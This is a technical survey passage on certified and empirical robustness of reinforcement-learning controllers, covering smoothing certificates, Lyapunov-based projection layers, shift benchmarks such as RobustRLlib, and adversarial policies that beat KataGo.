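The exact value of $p$ is unknown, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit. Kumar and colleagues compute this limit from 10,000 episodes at 95% confidence. If 9,500 episodes succeed, the limit is about 0.946, and the certified rates in the example drop slightly, from 0.87 to 0.866 and from 0.36 to 0.35. With 95 successes in 100 episodes, the limit would be 0.90, and the certified rates would fall to 0.78 and 0.23.

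When returns can take many values, the confidence limit must hold at all thresholds at once. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives such a limit by subtracting 0.014 from every estimated probability. On CartPole, where the agent earns 1 for each of up to 200 steps that it keeps the pole up, Kumar and colleagues instead compute a separate, stricter confidence limit for each step, and find that this works slightly better. The difference can be large for a very good agent. If the pole stayed up in all 10,000 episodes and the budget were twice the noise, the first method would certify a return of 116 and the second 175.

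Even an agent that wins all 10,000 rounds of a game has a lower limit of only 0.9997 on its success rate, so its certified success rate falls to one half at a budget of 3.4 times the noise. With noise of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, that budget is 0.34. Changing each of the 7,056 pixels in a single Pong frame by 1/255 uses 0.33. The 2020 attack on Pong agents could make a change of that size in every frame. Over 100 frames, it would need a budget of 3.3, at which the certified success rate is practically zero.

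### Returns on four tasks

Kumar and colleagues ran their experiments on Pong, Freeway, CartPole and Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. They shortened Pong to a single round, which usually takes about 100 steps. To attack agents without smoothing, they searched for perturbations that would make the agent choose the action with the lowest estimated value, and used their perturbation budget only when the loss exceeded a threshold.

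On CartPole and one-round Pong, the smoothed agent's certified return was higher than the return the ordinary agent achieved under this attack. The comparison is strong because the certificate covers every adversary within the budget, while the ordinary agent faced only one. Kumar and colleagues do not claim the same advantage for the other two tasks.

When attacked, the smoothed agents did far better than their certificates guaranteed. The experiments could not show whether the certificate was loose or the attack weak. Attacking a smoothed agent is difficult in practice because the agent acts on one random draw of noise, and a perturbation that works on average may fail for that draw.

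The method failed on full Pong, where the game continues until one player has 21 points. The certificate has to allow for environments in which one early perturbation affects all later rewards, but each round of Pong is almost a fresh start. With 25 independent rounds, each won with probability 0.95 under noise of 0.2, and a total perturbation budget of 0.4, the general certificate guarantees only 36% of the rounds. But an adversary attacking all 25 equally can use only 0.08 on each, since $0.08\times\sqrt{25}=0.4$. That leaves a success rate of 89% per round, and no other split of the budget does more damage. A certificate that assumed independent rounds would therefore be much stronger.

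### Certificates for single decisions

Another approach certifies the agent's action in each state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, average the estimated value of each action over noisy copies of the observation. Rescale these averages to lie between 0 and 1, and write $q_1$ for the best action's value and $q_2$ for the runner-up's. No perturbation shorter than

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1-\Delta)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2+\Delta)\right]$$

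can change the chosen action. Here $\Delta=\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/2m}$ allows for the error of averaging only $m$ copies, and $\alpha$ is the permitted chance that an estimate is off by more than this.

With values of 0.8 and 0.6, noise of 0.2, 10,000 copies and $\alpha=0.05$, this radius is about 0.05. In many states, though, the best two actions differ far less in value, because the agent can correct one wrong move at the next step. If the values are 0.51 and 0.50, certifying any radius takes about 60,000 copies of a single observation.

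*Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) avoids this by counting votes. Each noisy copy counts as one vote for the action with the highest estimated value, and the vote shares replace $q_1$ and $q_2$. If the best action gets 95% of the votes and the runner-up 5%, the radius is 0.33 before allowing for sampling error, however close their estimated values are. Sun, Gao and Weng are not the group that designed the director and actor attack.

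Since certified actions guarantee the return only if they cover the whole episode, CROP also certifies the return itself, in two ways. The first uses a limit on how fast a smoothed policy's average return can change as the perturbation grows. For a success rate, this limit is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$ per unit of perturbation, so in the running example a budget of 0.1 gives a certified success rate of 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, whereas policy smoothing certifies 0.87. The second searches the trajectories that permitted perturbations could produce and takes the lowest return. Wu and colleagues applied these certificates to agents from several existing robust training methods, on two Atari games, CartPole and a simulated motorway. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, point out that CROP assumes an adversary that does not adapt to events during the episode.

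### The cost of the noise

Even without an attack, a smoothed agent can earn only the return that noisy observations allow. Sun and colleagues found that earlier smoothed agents had much lower unattacked returns than agents without smoothing and withstood attacks little better. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), which studies agents that must reach their goals without colliding, reports that smoothing with noise of 0.1 cut the success rate to about 65% for all the policies it compared. The paper therefore deploys the policy without noise and reports the certificate only as a check on smoothness, so the certificate does not cover the deployed policy.

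Sun and colleagues reduce the reward lost to smoothing noise by training agents to handle it. Their S-DQN adds a network that removes noise from the observation before passing it to a trained value network. S-PPO, the version for continuous actions, trains the policy with smoothing and uses the median of the actions proposed for noisy copies of the observation. Under the strongest attack tested, the two methods received on average 2.16 times the reward of earlier smoothed agents and 2.13 times that of the best robustly trained agents without smoothing.

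They also strengthened the attack by computing each perturbation on the noisy observations the agent sees. The table shows S-DQN's scores when the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05.

| Game | No attack | Standard gradient attack | Attack computed with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.4 | 19.4 | 18.4 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 32.0 | 6.6 |
| RoadRunner | 47,480 | 17,740 | 0 |

On Freeway, the standard attack made the agent look almost immune. This supports the suspicion that weak attacks explain some of the smoothed agents' earlier scores. The low scores do not contradict any certificate, because changing all 7,056 pixels of a single frame by 0.05 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 4.2, far beyond the budgets that can be certified with noise of 0.1.

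### Training for a larger certificate

Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the policy to have a better certificate as well as to cope with noise. Their loss rewards a wide gap between the values of the best two actions, because a wider gap makes the choice harder to change. Adding this loss to ordinary value learning made the network overestimate values, so they train one network in the ordinary way on noisy observations and a second to imitate the first one's choices while widening the gap.

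In CartPole with five frames of observation and noise of 0.4, CAMP doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0, compared with training on noisy observations alone. It also clearly improved the certificates for simulated driving, but the gains on Atari games were small. Training took about twice as long on most tasks, and 28 GPU-hours instead of 13 on one-round Pong. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested without noise, the scores were close to those of ordinary training. The largest drop was on five-frame CartPole, from 199.5 to 195.8. The method works only for discrete actions.

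The gap explains only part of the improvement. Over 10,000 CartPole episodes, the smallest gap was zero for ordinary noisy training and at most 0.0002 for CAMP, so CAMP left the most fragile states almost as fragile. The higher certified returns must come from how the agent acts over whole episodes, including how well it recovers from a wrong action.

Mu and colleagues try to improve the calculation instead of the policy. They compute the lower limit on the expected return directly, as a convex optimisation problem, and report tighter limits than Kumar and colleagues, especially on Freeway at larger budgets. There is little room for such a gain, because the one-step game above can have many reward levels, each with its own threshold, and an adversary then achieves the certified probability at all of them at once. A method that uses only the noisy agent's returns can therefore tighten the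 limit only by reducing the allowance for sampling error or improving the spacing of the thresholds.

ReCePS also covers adversaries whose budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the observations. Policy smoothing already covers these adversaries, because any limit on that sum also holds for the square root of the summed squared changes.

### Changed actions and changed dynamics

The more substantial extension in ReCePS covers attacks in which the adversary may replace a limited number of the agent's actions. The agent prepares for this by deliberately choosing a bad action with some probability at every step.

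Random actions limit how much an adversary can raise the probability of failure. Suppose there are two actions, as in CartPole, and the agent takes the worse one 10% of the time. Whatever action the adversary forces, the agent would have taken it by chance with a probability of at least 0.1, so one forced action can make any outcome at most ten times as likely. If the agent fails in 0.1% of episodes without an attack, it fails in at most 1% with one forced action and 10% with two, and with three the limit reaches 100%. Mu and colleagues use a finer measure of the change, the Rényi divergence, and optimise the resulting limit numerically. In their CartPole experiments, more random actions made the policy more robust to the attack. On a real machine, the deliberate mistakes would have their own drawbacks.

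None of these certificates covers a change in the transition model, and even forcing the agent's actions cannot in general reproduce the effect of such a change. Extending the method to transitions is difficult in practice because the noise has to be present when the agent is in use. An engineer can add noise to a sensor reading or a motor command, but cannot make the friction of a real floor vary at random from one step to the next.

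The success rate $p$ also applies only to the environment in which it was measured. If friction changes after certification, the agent may succeed less often even without an adversary, in which case the formula uses a value of $p$ that is too high. Running another 10,000 episodes under the new friction gives a valid certificate for that friction. In simulation, the original runs took between about 20 minutes for CartPole and four hours for Freeway. On a real robot, 10,000 attempts of 20 seconds each would take about 56 hours, not counting the time to reset the robot between attempts.

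## Neural controllers confined to provably stabilising actions

Unlike policy smoothing, classical robust control protects against changes in the dynamics, but mostly with linear controllers. *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick et al., 2020) combines its guarantees with a neural network. The network proposes an action, and a final layer replaces it with the closest action that provably moves the system towards its target under every permitted disturbance. The guarantee holds for any network weights, so it does not depend on how well training went.

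### A measure that must keep falling

The designer starts with a linear model and a limit on its error:

$$\dot x=Ax+Bu+Gw,\qquad \lVert w\rVert\le\lVert Cx+Du\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the state relative to the target, $\dot x$ its rate of change, $u$ the action and $w$ the disturbance. The designer has to know all five matrices. The disturbance may depend on the state and the action, so it can represent the error from treating a nonlinear system as linear. It may also change at every moment, which makes it stronger than a constant error in the value of a mass.

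The limit on the disturbance shrinks to zero as the state and action approach zero. The model therefore excludes a steady wind that keeps pushing on a drone once it has reached its target. For less structured disturbances, Donti and colleagues give a version that limits the gain instead.

A Lyapunov function $V$ measures how far the system is from its target. It is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If it always satisfies $\dot V\le-\alpha V$, it shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha t}$, and the state converges to the target. Ordinary distance usually fails this condition. For example, a pole that is upright but swinging will move away from upright whatever the motor does, so $V$ has to weigh angle and speed together.

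Donti and colleagues use $V=x^\top Px$ and find $P$ by solving a matrix inequality. A standard solver returns $P$ together with a linear controller $u=Kx$ that achieves the required decrease under every permitted disturbance. The worst disturbance at each state has a simple formula, because it maximises a linear function over a ball. When $D=0$, the safe actions are those with

$$2x^\top PBu\le -x^\top(2PA+\alpha P)x-2\lVert G^\top Px\rVert\,\lVert Cx\rVert$$

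At least one safe action always exists, because $Kx$ satisfies the inequality in every state.

### The projection in one dimension

For example, the system $\dot x=x+u+w$ with $|w|\le0.5|x|$ moves away from zero without control. With $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$, the inequality becomes $2xu\le-4x^2$. At $x=1$, every action of −2 or below is safe.

| Proposed action | Worst rate of change of $x$ | Action after projection | Worst rate after projection |
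|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1.2 | 0.3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −1.8 | −0.3 | −2 | −0.5 |
| −3 | −1.5 | −3 | −1.5 |

The action −1.8 would also bring the state back to zero, but more slowly than $\alpha$ requires, so the layer corrects it too.

For any number of actions, write the inequality as $\eta^\top u\le\zeta$ and the network's proposal as $\hat u$. The layer then computes

$$u=\hat u-\max\left\{0,\frac{\eta^\top\hat u-\zeta}{\eta^\top\eta}\right\}\eta$$

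In the example, $\eta=2$ and $\zeta=-4$, so a proposal of −1.2 becomes −1.2 − 0.4 × 2 = −2. If $D$ is not zero, the safe set has a curved boundary, and the layer has to run an iterative solver.

### Training through the projection

A safe proposal passes through the layer unchanged, and so does its gradient. If the controller has only one action and proposes an unsafe value, the gradient is zero, because changing the proposal from −1.2 to −1.3 still produces an output of −2. With several actions, the layer blocks only the part of the gradient that points in the direction of the correction.

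Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warn that training can get stuck indefinitely if the gradient has no component in the directions the safeguard lets through. They add a penalty on the squared distance between the proposed and the safe action, which pulls proposals back towards the safe set. They also test a layer that moves every action towards the centre of the safe set, which lets gradients through in all directions but alters actions that were already safe. On a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, their safeguarded training did about as well as training without a safeguard, or better.

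Donti and colleagues have the network add a correction to $Kx$, so it starts from a controller that is already safe. One can also treat the projection as part of the environment, so that the agent needs no gradient from it but has to learn its effect from experience. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares this option with passing gradients through the projection.

### What the guarantee covers

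For every disturbance within the limit, the state converges to the target at the chosen rate, even while the network is still learning. This guarantees stability but not low cost. In the example, $u=-100x$ is safe in every state. If the cost is the integral of $x^2+u^2$, this controller has a cost of 50.5 from $x=1$ without any disturbance, while the best one, $u=-2.41x$, has a cost of 2.41. Training still has to find a low-cost policy among the safe ones, and there is no bound on how suboptimal the result may be.

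Beyond the limit, the guarantee lapses. With $u=-2x$, a disturbance of $1.2x$ makes the state grow by about 22% per second.

The proof also assumes that the controller updates its action continuously. If the controller $u=-100x$ updates its action only every 0.05 seconds, the time step in the cart-pole tests, the state jumps from 1 to −4.1 in one step and then diverges. Donti and colleagues therefore chose time steps short enough to approximate continuous control reasonably well.

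For the cart-pole and the quadrotor, the error limit is approximate. Donti and colleagues fitted $C$ and $D$ on a grid of 50 points per variable, so they checked the limit only at those points, and they call the result "potentially slightly inexact". The fit also holds only in a region around the target. In the main text they argue that the state can never leave this region if it starts close enough to the target, but they write in an appendix that their procedure ensures this only approximately. The argument also leaves out the action, although the cart-pole fit assumes a force of at most 10, which the projection does not enforce.

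### Losses on five systems

The tests used a cart-pole, a quadrotor in a vertical plane, a small electricity grid and two randomly generated systems with five state variables each. Donti and colleagues trained the projected network in two ways, with PPO and with a planner that uses the true dynamics. Each cell gives the average loss under the original dynamics, then under an adversarial disturbance. Lower is better.

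| System | PPO | Robust linear control | Robust adversarial RL | Projected, planner | Projected, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, $D=0$ | 21 / unstable | 253 / 1009 | 27 / unstable | 69 / 1111 | 33 / 2321 |
| Synthetic, $D\ne0$ | 82 / unstable | 199 / 1900 | 147 / unstable | 69 / 1855 | 80 / 1669 |
| Cart-pole | 7.2 / 172.1 | 10.2 / 42.2 | 8.3 / 41.2 | 9.7 / 50.0 | 8.4 / 16.3 |
| Quadrotor | 7.7 / 137.6 | 13.8 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 63.1 | 11.0 / 25.7 | 8.3 / 26.5 |
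| Microgrid | 0.61 / unstable | 0.73 / 0.99 | 0.67 / 2.17 | 0.61 / 7.68 | 0.61 / 8.91 |

Both projected networks beat robust linear control on all five systems under the original dynamics. They also stayed stable under attack, as the theory predicts, but stability did not ensure low losses. On the microgrid, their losses under attack were eight to nine times those of the linear controller.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, the method of Pinto and colleagues, had mixed results. It became unstable on both synthetic systems. Its loss was about the same as that of robust linear control on the cart-pole and the quadrotor, and about a quarter of the projected networks' loss on the microgrid. Donti and colleagues write in their summary that it and the non-robust methods became unstable or had much larger losses, which is wrong for the microgrid.

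The test disturbances came from a gradient search run separately for each controller. Every 10 steps, it looked for the disturbance within the stated limit that would most increase the loss over the next 40 steps. The robust linear controller and the projected networks therefore faced only disturbances they had been designed for, while ordinary PPO had no projection to enforce the limit. The comparison between the two PPO versions is otherwise fair, since both add a correction to the robust controller $Kx$ and differ only in the projection.

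As in the earlier attack tests, the true worst-case losses may be higher than the measured ones, and the gap may differ between controllers. Donti and colleagues drew the matrix $C$ for the microgrid at random, so the microgrid scores are weak evidence about real grids.

### What the guarantee costs

The projection adds little to the running time when it has a closed form. On the quadrotor, 50 test episodes run in parallel took 1.30 seconds with it and 1.19 seconds without it. The cart-pole needs the iterative solver, which raised the test time from 0.84 to 13.4 seconds and the training time from 1.5 to 11.5 hours.

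Allowing for larger disturbances also makes the controller more conservative. If the scalar example had to withstand disturbances of up to $3|x|$, the weakest safe controller would be $u=-4.5x$. Its cost without disturbance is 3.04, 26% above the optimum. On another synthetic system, where no method became unstable, the projection raised PPO's loss by about 10% both with and without the attack.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) quantifies this loss of performance for linear controllers. The adversary's penalty is $\gamma^2$ per unit of squared disturbance (2.0736 in the earlier scalar game), so a lower $\gamma$ makes the adversary stronger. The paper proves upper and lower bounds on the extra control cost in ordinary conditions. Both bounds grow like $\gamma^{-4}$, so halving $\gamma$ multiplies them by 16.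 The upper bound is small for systems that are easy to steer in every direction.

Scale is a harder problem because the largest system had six state variables, and a valid error limit is difficult to obtain for bigger ones. A rigorous alternative to the grid lists the extreme values that the derivatives of the dynamics can take. With $s$ state variables and $a$ actions, the list can have up to $2^{(s+a)^2}$ entries, which is $2^{64}$ for a system the size of the quadrotor. Unlike all five systems, a runner such as HalfCheetah also has no resting state to return to, so the designer would first have to define what it should converge to, such as a particular gait.

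### Learned Lyapunov functions and larger systems

*LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) applies the projection one stage earlier. The network receives the matrices of a linear system and outputs a controller together with its certificate, and the final layer projects this output onto the set of solutions to the matrix inequality. One trained network can handle a family of disturbed linear systems without calling a solver for each. Tang et al. prove that the projection converges to a valid solution, but the program stops after a fixed number of iterations, so a user would still have to check the result.

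For nonlinear systems, researchers often train the Lyapunov function $V$ as a second neural network. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) did this for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions. A verifier searches for states where $V$ does not decrease, and training continues on these counterexamples until the verifier proves that none remain. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) notes that work on continuous-time systems often relies on such counterexamples. Unlike the projection layer, this method gives no guarantee until the verifier succeeds, which may never happen.

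The verifier has to cover infinitely many states. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used program that computes linear upper and lower bounds on the change in $V$ over a box of states, and splits the box in two if the bounds are too loose to decide. The program can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor, but if it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive. Unlike checking a grid of test points, this method is rigorous, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten pieces per variable, the twelve variables usual for a quadrotor in three dimensions need a trillion boxes.

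The systems in recent work are therefore small. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) is closest to the setting of Donti and colleagues because it allows any disturbance up to a state-dependent limit, although its dynamics are nonlinear. It reports successful tests on six systems but acknowledges that verification can become intractable as the dimension grows. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) finds certificates for one family of random systems with three to five dimensions, where an earlier method failed, and trains controllers for four systems, including a pendulum with two state variables. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (2025) starts from already trained policies and lets $V$ rise briefly as long as it falls on a weighted average over several steps.

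Many of these methods also need an accurate model. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) estimates the model from recordings, provided the dynamics are a combination of known functions. The Lyapunov benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) is a planar quadrotor. The alpha-beta-CROWN team, which proposed the benchmark, replaced the quadrotor's dynamics with a small neural network. A proof for that network applies to the quadrotor only if someone bounds the difference between the network and the quadrotor's dynamics.

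Dividing a large system into parts may keep verification manageable. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) gives each unit its own controller, which takes neighbouring units' states into account. This approach suits systems of many loosely connected units better than a walking robot, whose joints all affect one another strongly.

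## What tests under shifted conditions can establish

All the neural controllers with stability proofs control small systems. For a humanoid robot or a car that steers by camera, researchers rely on tests. They train a policy, freeze it, change the environment and record the score.

Several benchmarks standardise such tests. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) has more than 60 tasks and can disturb observations, actions, rewards and dynamics. *RRLS* (2024) varies the physical parameters of simulated robots. Both evaluated only four robust algorithms, according to *RobustRLlib* (2026), which compared many more.

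### Twenty algorithms and 220 changed environments

The main comparison covers 14 robust and 6 ordinary algorithms. Eight of them learn online, by interacting with a simulator, and the other twelve learn offline from recorded data. Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm five times from different random starts, then ran every frozen policy for 20 episodes in each changed environment. There are 110 such environments for online methods and 110 for offline ones. In each group, 72 are versions of Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d with altered gravity, morphology or motor strength, and the rest involve robot arms and hands, mazes and vehicles.

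Each changed quantity has four levels. The table gives examples as changes from the normal value.

| Task and quantity | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, gravity | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Online maze, motor strength | −20% | +20% | +40% | −40% |
| Robot arm, motor strength | −60% | −80% | −90% | +100% |
| Racing car, surface friction | ±10% | +20% | −20% | −30%, −40% |

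The levels are supposed to measure distance from normal conditions, but only the first row follows that rule strictly. In the maze, a 20% decrease and a 20% increase are equally far from normal but belong to different levels. For the robot arm, doubling the motor strength counts as a bigger shift than cutting it to a tenth. If the levels were ordered partly by how much each change hurt the policies, that ordering produces some of the decline in scores from level 1 to level 4.

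To average over tasks, Chen and colleagues convert each mean return $\bar R$ to a score

$$S=100\,\frac{\bar R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

with two fixed reference returns per task. For Hopper these are −20, from a random policy, and 3234, from an expert, so a return of 1600 scores about 50. Other tasks use other references. In the offline maze, 100 stands for what implicit Q-learning (IQL), one of the ordinary offline methods, achieves without any shift. Ten points are therefore worth 325 units of return on Hopper and a third of a goal per episode in that maze. An average over tasks depends on these choices, though the comparison between two methods on one task does not.

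### A lead that halves as the shifts grow

The robust methods scored higher on average than the ordinary ones at every level of shift. Their lead was 10.3 points at level 1 and 5.1 at level 4, and both groups scored lower as the shifts grew.

This lead probably overstates the benefit of robust training, because the two groups differ in other ways. Six of the 14 robust methods learn online, compared with two of the six ordinary ones. If online methods scored 20 points more than offline methods for reasons unrelated to robustness, the robust group's larger share of online methods would give it a lead of about 2 points. Chen and colleagues therefore also compare robust methods with the ordinary algorithms they build on, where the benchmark includes them. Figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

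| Family | Examples | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over all ordinary methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, changed training environment | Domain randomisation, force adversary | 6.6 [3.8, 9.6] | 9.6 [7.3, 11.8] |
| Online, changed learning rule | Learned observation adversary | 5.5 [2.8, 8.3] | 9.5 [7.2, 11.8] |
| Offline, changed learning rule | RFQI | 3.8 [0.8, 6.4] | 2.9 [1.3, 4.4] |
| Offline, generative model of the dynamics | Worst case over several learned models | 2.5 [−0.3, 4.9] | 9.8 [7.9, 11.7] |
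| Offline, changed training data | Rewritten records | −0.1 [−2.7, 2.1] | 7.6 [4.2, 11.1] |

The generative methods have the largest gain in the last column, but most of it comes from IQL, the strong method they build on. They gain 2.5 points over IQL itself, and the interval includes zero. The two online families gain the most over their own base algorithms, but their intervals overlap too much to rank them. All these intervals reflect variation between training runs on the chosen tasks, not how much the gains would vary on other tasks.

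The comparison with the base algorithm is also uneven. Two of the three online methods with a changed learning rule trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base, trained for 2 million, so some of the 5.5-point difference may come from longer training. Chen and colleagues kept these training lengths because the original experiments had used them.

### Did the methods with theorems do better?

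RFQI has a finite-sample guarantee, and its family has the smallest gain over the ordinary methods. The benchmark doesn't include ordinary FQI, so RFQI is left out of the comparison with base algorithms. Its robust update could be helping a weak base method. Chen and colleagues also gave RFQI an advantage by letting it keep its best network from training, while the other methods had to use their last.

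In most of these tests, the changed simulator lies outside the uncertainty set that RFQI's theorem covers, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

In a separate set of tests on Hopper, SAC with domain randomisation was the best online method under changed dynamics. Engineers adopted domain randomisation before anyone had proved a bound for it. Three of the five dynamics tests changed the motor strength, which the method had also varied in training, but to values outside its training range. Under perturbed observations, the best online method combined training against a learned adversary with a memory and a smoothness penalty. The penalty comes from the theorem on lost value, so theory may have helped, but the method also trained for longer. It also led under perturbed actions, which it was not designed for.

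Overall, methods with stronger theorems did not score higher. This is weak evidence about whether theory helps in designing a method, because there were only one or two methods of each kind and they used different base algorithms.

### Shifts in combination

Real machines face several changes at once. Chen and colleagues tested the strongest online and the strongest offline robust method on Hopper under combined changes in friction, mass, motor strength, pushes, noise and delay. On a second task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, they combined changes in dynamics, timing, sensing and goal position. Both methods fell below half their normal score on both tasks, and each combination lowered scores more than any single change in it.

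What a test measures can matter as much as which shifts it applies. When a simulated arm had to open a drawer, PPO with domain randomisation succeeded 99.6% of the time, as often as a robust safe method. But PPO exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while the safe method stayed within it in 84% of episodes.

The size of a change to the input does not predict how much it will reduce performance. In tests of a model that turns camera images into robot movements, blurring the images reduced performance to a third of normal. A brightness change altered the images seven times as much but barely reduced performance.

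### Defences that cost more than the attacks

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026), in *RoAd-RL*, report less favourable results for a different kind of defence, which filters observations before they reach the policy. They tested it on six trained agents with perturbed observations. The score is averaged over several attack strengths, and a score of 1 means no loss compared with an unattacked, undefended agent.

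| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Attack detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander, DQN, one gradient step | 0.79 | 0.81 | −2.02 |
| Moon lander, SAC, ten gradient steps | 0.59 | 0.75 | −0.63 |
| Motorway driving, SAC, ten gradient steps | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

The detector replaces suspicious observations with the last one it classified as clean, so the agent lacks current information. On the motorway, the attack did no harm, while averaging the observations reduced the return by almost half.

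The two benchmarks' results conflict less than they appear to, because Chen and colleagues tested training methods and Mohan and colleagues tested filters added after training. But the second study shows that a defence can fail even when there is no adversary. It also shows that scores can mislead, because PPO had learned to land so badly that the attacks raised its average return by 28% to 47%. Mohan and colleagues rightly decline to call this robustness.

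### What 300 successes prove

A benchmark's fixed grid gives scores at the points on the grid. To say something about other conditions, one needs a random sample of them. Suppose that an engineer specifies a distribution of environments, draws 300 independently, and runs one episode of a finished policy in each. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failure would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx0.049$$

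and for any higher rate it would be smaller still. After 300 successes, the engineer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The calculation assumes nothing about the network or how it was trained. In general, $n$ successes without a failure give a limit of about $3/n$. With a single failure, the engineer would need 473 episodes to reach the same 1%. Twenty successes, the number of episodes per condition in RobustRLlib, only put the failure rate below 14%.

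The engineer also has to choose the policy before the test. If she tests 20 policies on the same environments and picks one without failures, there are 20 chances for a policy to pass by luck. Dividing the permitted 5% error among the policies corrects for this, but raises the requirement from 300 to 597 environments.

The limit applies only to the average failure rate over the distribution, and a limit on the average is much weaker than a limit on the robust value. A policy that always fails in one environment can still have a failure rate of 0.1% if the distribution gives that environment a probability of 0.001. The chance that 300 draws all miss that environment is 74%. If the environment belongs to the uncertainty set, the policy's robust value may be terrible even though the policy passed every test.

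### When deployment differs from the test

If the distribution of whole episodes in deployment is within a total-variation distance $d$ of the test distribution, the probability of any event, including failure, can rise by at most $d$. The upper limit on the failure probability after 300 successes therefore becomes 1% plus $d$.

This limit works well for a change in the mix of environments. If 5% of deployments take place on ice, which the test did not include, and the rest resemble the test, then $d$ is at most 0.05 and the limit is 6%. The limit is much looser for a change that affects every step, because small differences accumulate across steps.

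To see how, run the test environment and the deployment environment side by side from the same starting state. As long as the two runs have been identical, the policy receives the same observations and can take the same action in both. Suppose that the distributions of the next state differ by at most 0.001. It is then possible to draw the two next states so that they coincide with probability at least 0.999, a standard fact that *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) also uses. The chance that the runs are still identical after 1,000 steps is at least

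$$0.999^{1000}\approx0.37$$

so the distributions of whole episodes differ by at most 0.63. The limit on the failure rate is now 64%.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) proves the corresponding inequality for the state after any number of steps, and shows with a two-state example that it cannot be improved. In the test environment, a good state always leads back to itself, but in deployment it leads to a permanent bad state with probability 0.001 per step. The policy never fails in the test, however long it runs, but 63% of its 1,000-step episodes in deployment end in the bad state.

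| Shift per step | Possible rise in failure rate, 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | almost 100% |

To keep the limit at 2% for episodes of 1,000 steps, the shift has to stay below about one in 100,000 per step. Few engineers could show that a simulator is this accurate.

Discounting reduces the effect because later steps count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a shift of 0.001 per step can lower the value by at most 9 on a scale of 100, according to Lobel and Parr's version of the bound. The older version gives 9.9, but it grows in proportion to the shift and reaches 198 at a shift of 0.02, where Lobel and Parr's gives 66.

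Most real shifts do less damage than these limits allow. A robot that steps slightly to the left of where it would have stepped usually recovers, but under total variation, episodes that differ slightly count the same as episodes that differ completely. In a deterministic simulator, even a slight change of gravity makes $d$ equal to 1, its maximum, so the engineer has to test under the changed gravity directly.

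### What a failed search leaves open

Random draws tend to miss rare failures, so researchers also search for them with an adversary. If an adversary within the permitted limits reduces the return to 40, the worst-case return is 40 or less, up to sampling error. An unsuccessful search does not establish a lower bound on the worst-case return, because a better adversary might exist. In the attacks on the moon lander, for example, ten gradient steps reduced the DQN agent's return less than a single step did, so the ten-step search had missed worse perturbations that were within its reach.

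Go programs provide a larger example. The policy is superhuman, and the rules of the game settle which attacks are permitted. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes adversaries trained to beat KataGo, a leading program. They win by a "cyclic" attack, in which KataGo fails to detect that a ring-shaped group of its stones is about to be captured. The adversaries are otherwise so weak that amateurs beat them. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but the paper reports no known case of anyone exploiting the weakness before.

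*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defences. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of training games from hand-made positions with cyclic groups. For the second, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, in case the old architecture caused the blind spot.

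The first two defences worked against the attacks they were built for. The original adversary had won 97% of its games against an undefended KataGo, but it never beat the program trained on the hand-made positions. After nine rounds, the second program lost only a few per cent of its games to the adversaries it had trained against. Then Tseng and colleagues trained new adversaries against each finished program. The last column gives the program's search effort per move, and more search makes the program stronger.

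| Defence | New adversary | Adversary's wins | Search steps per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic attack, trained separately | 81% | 512 |
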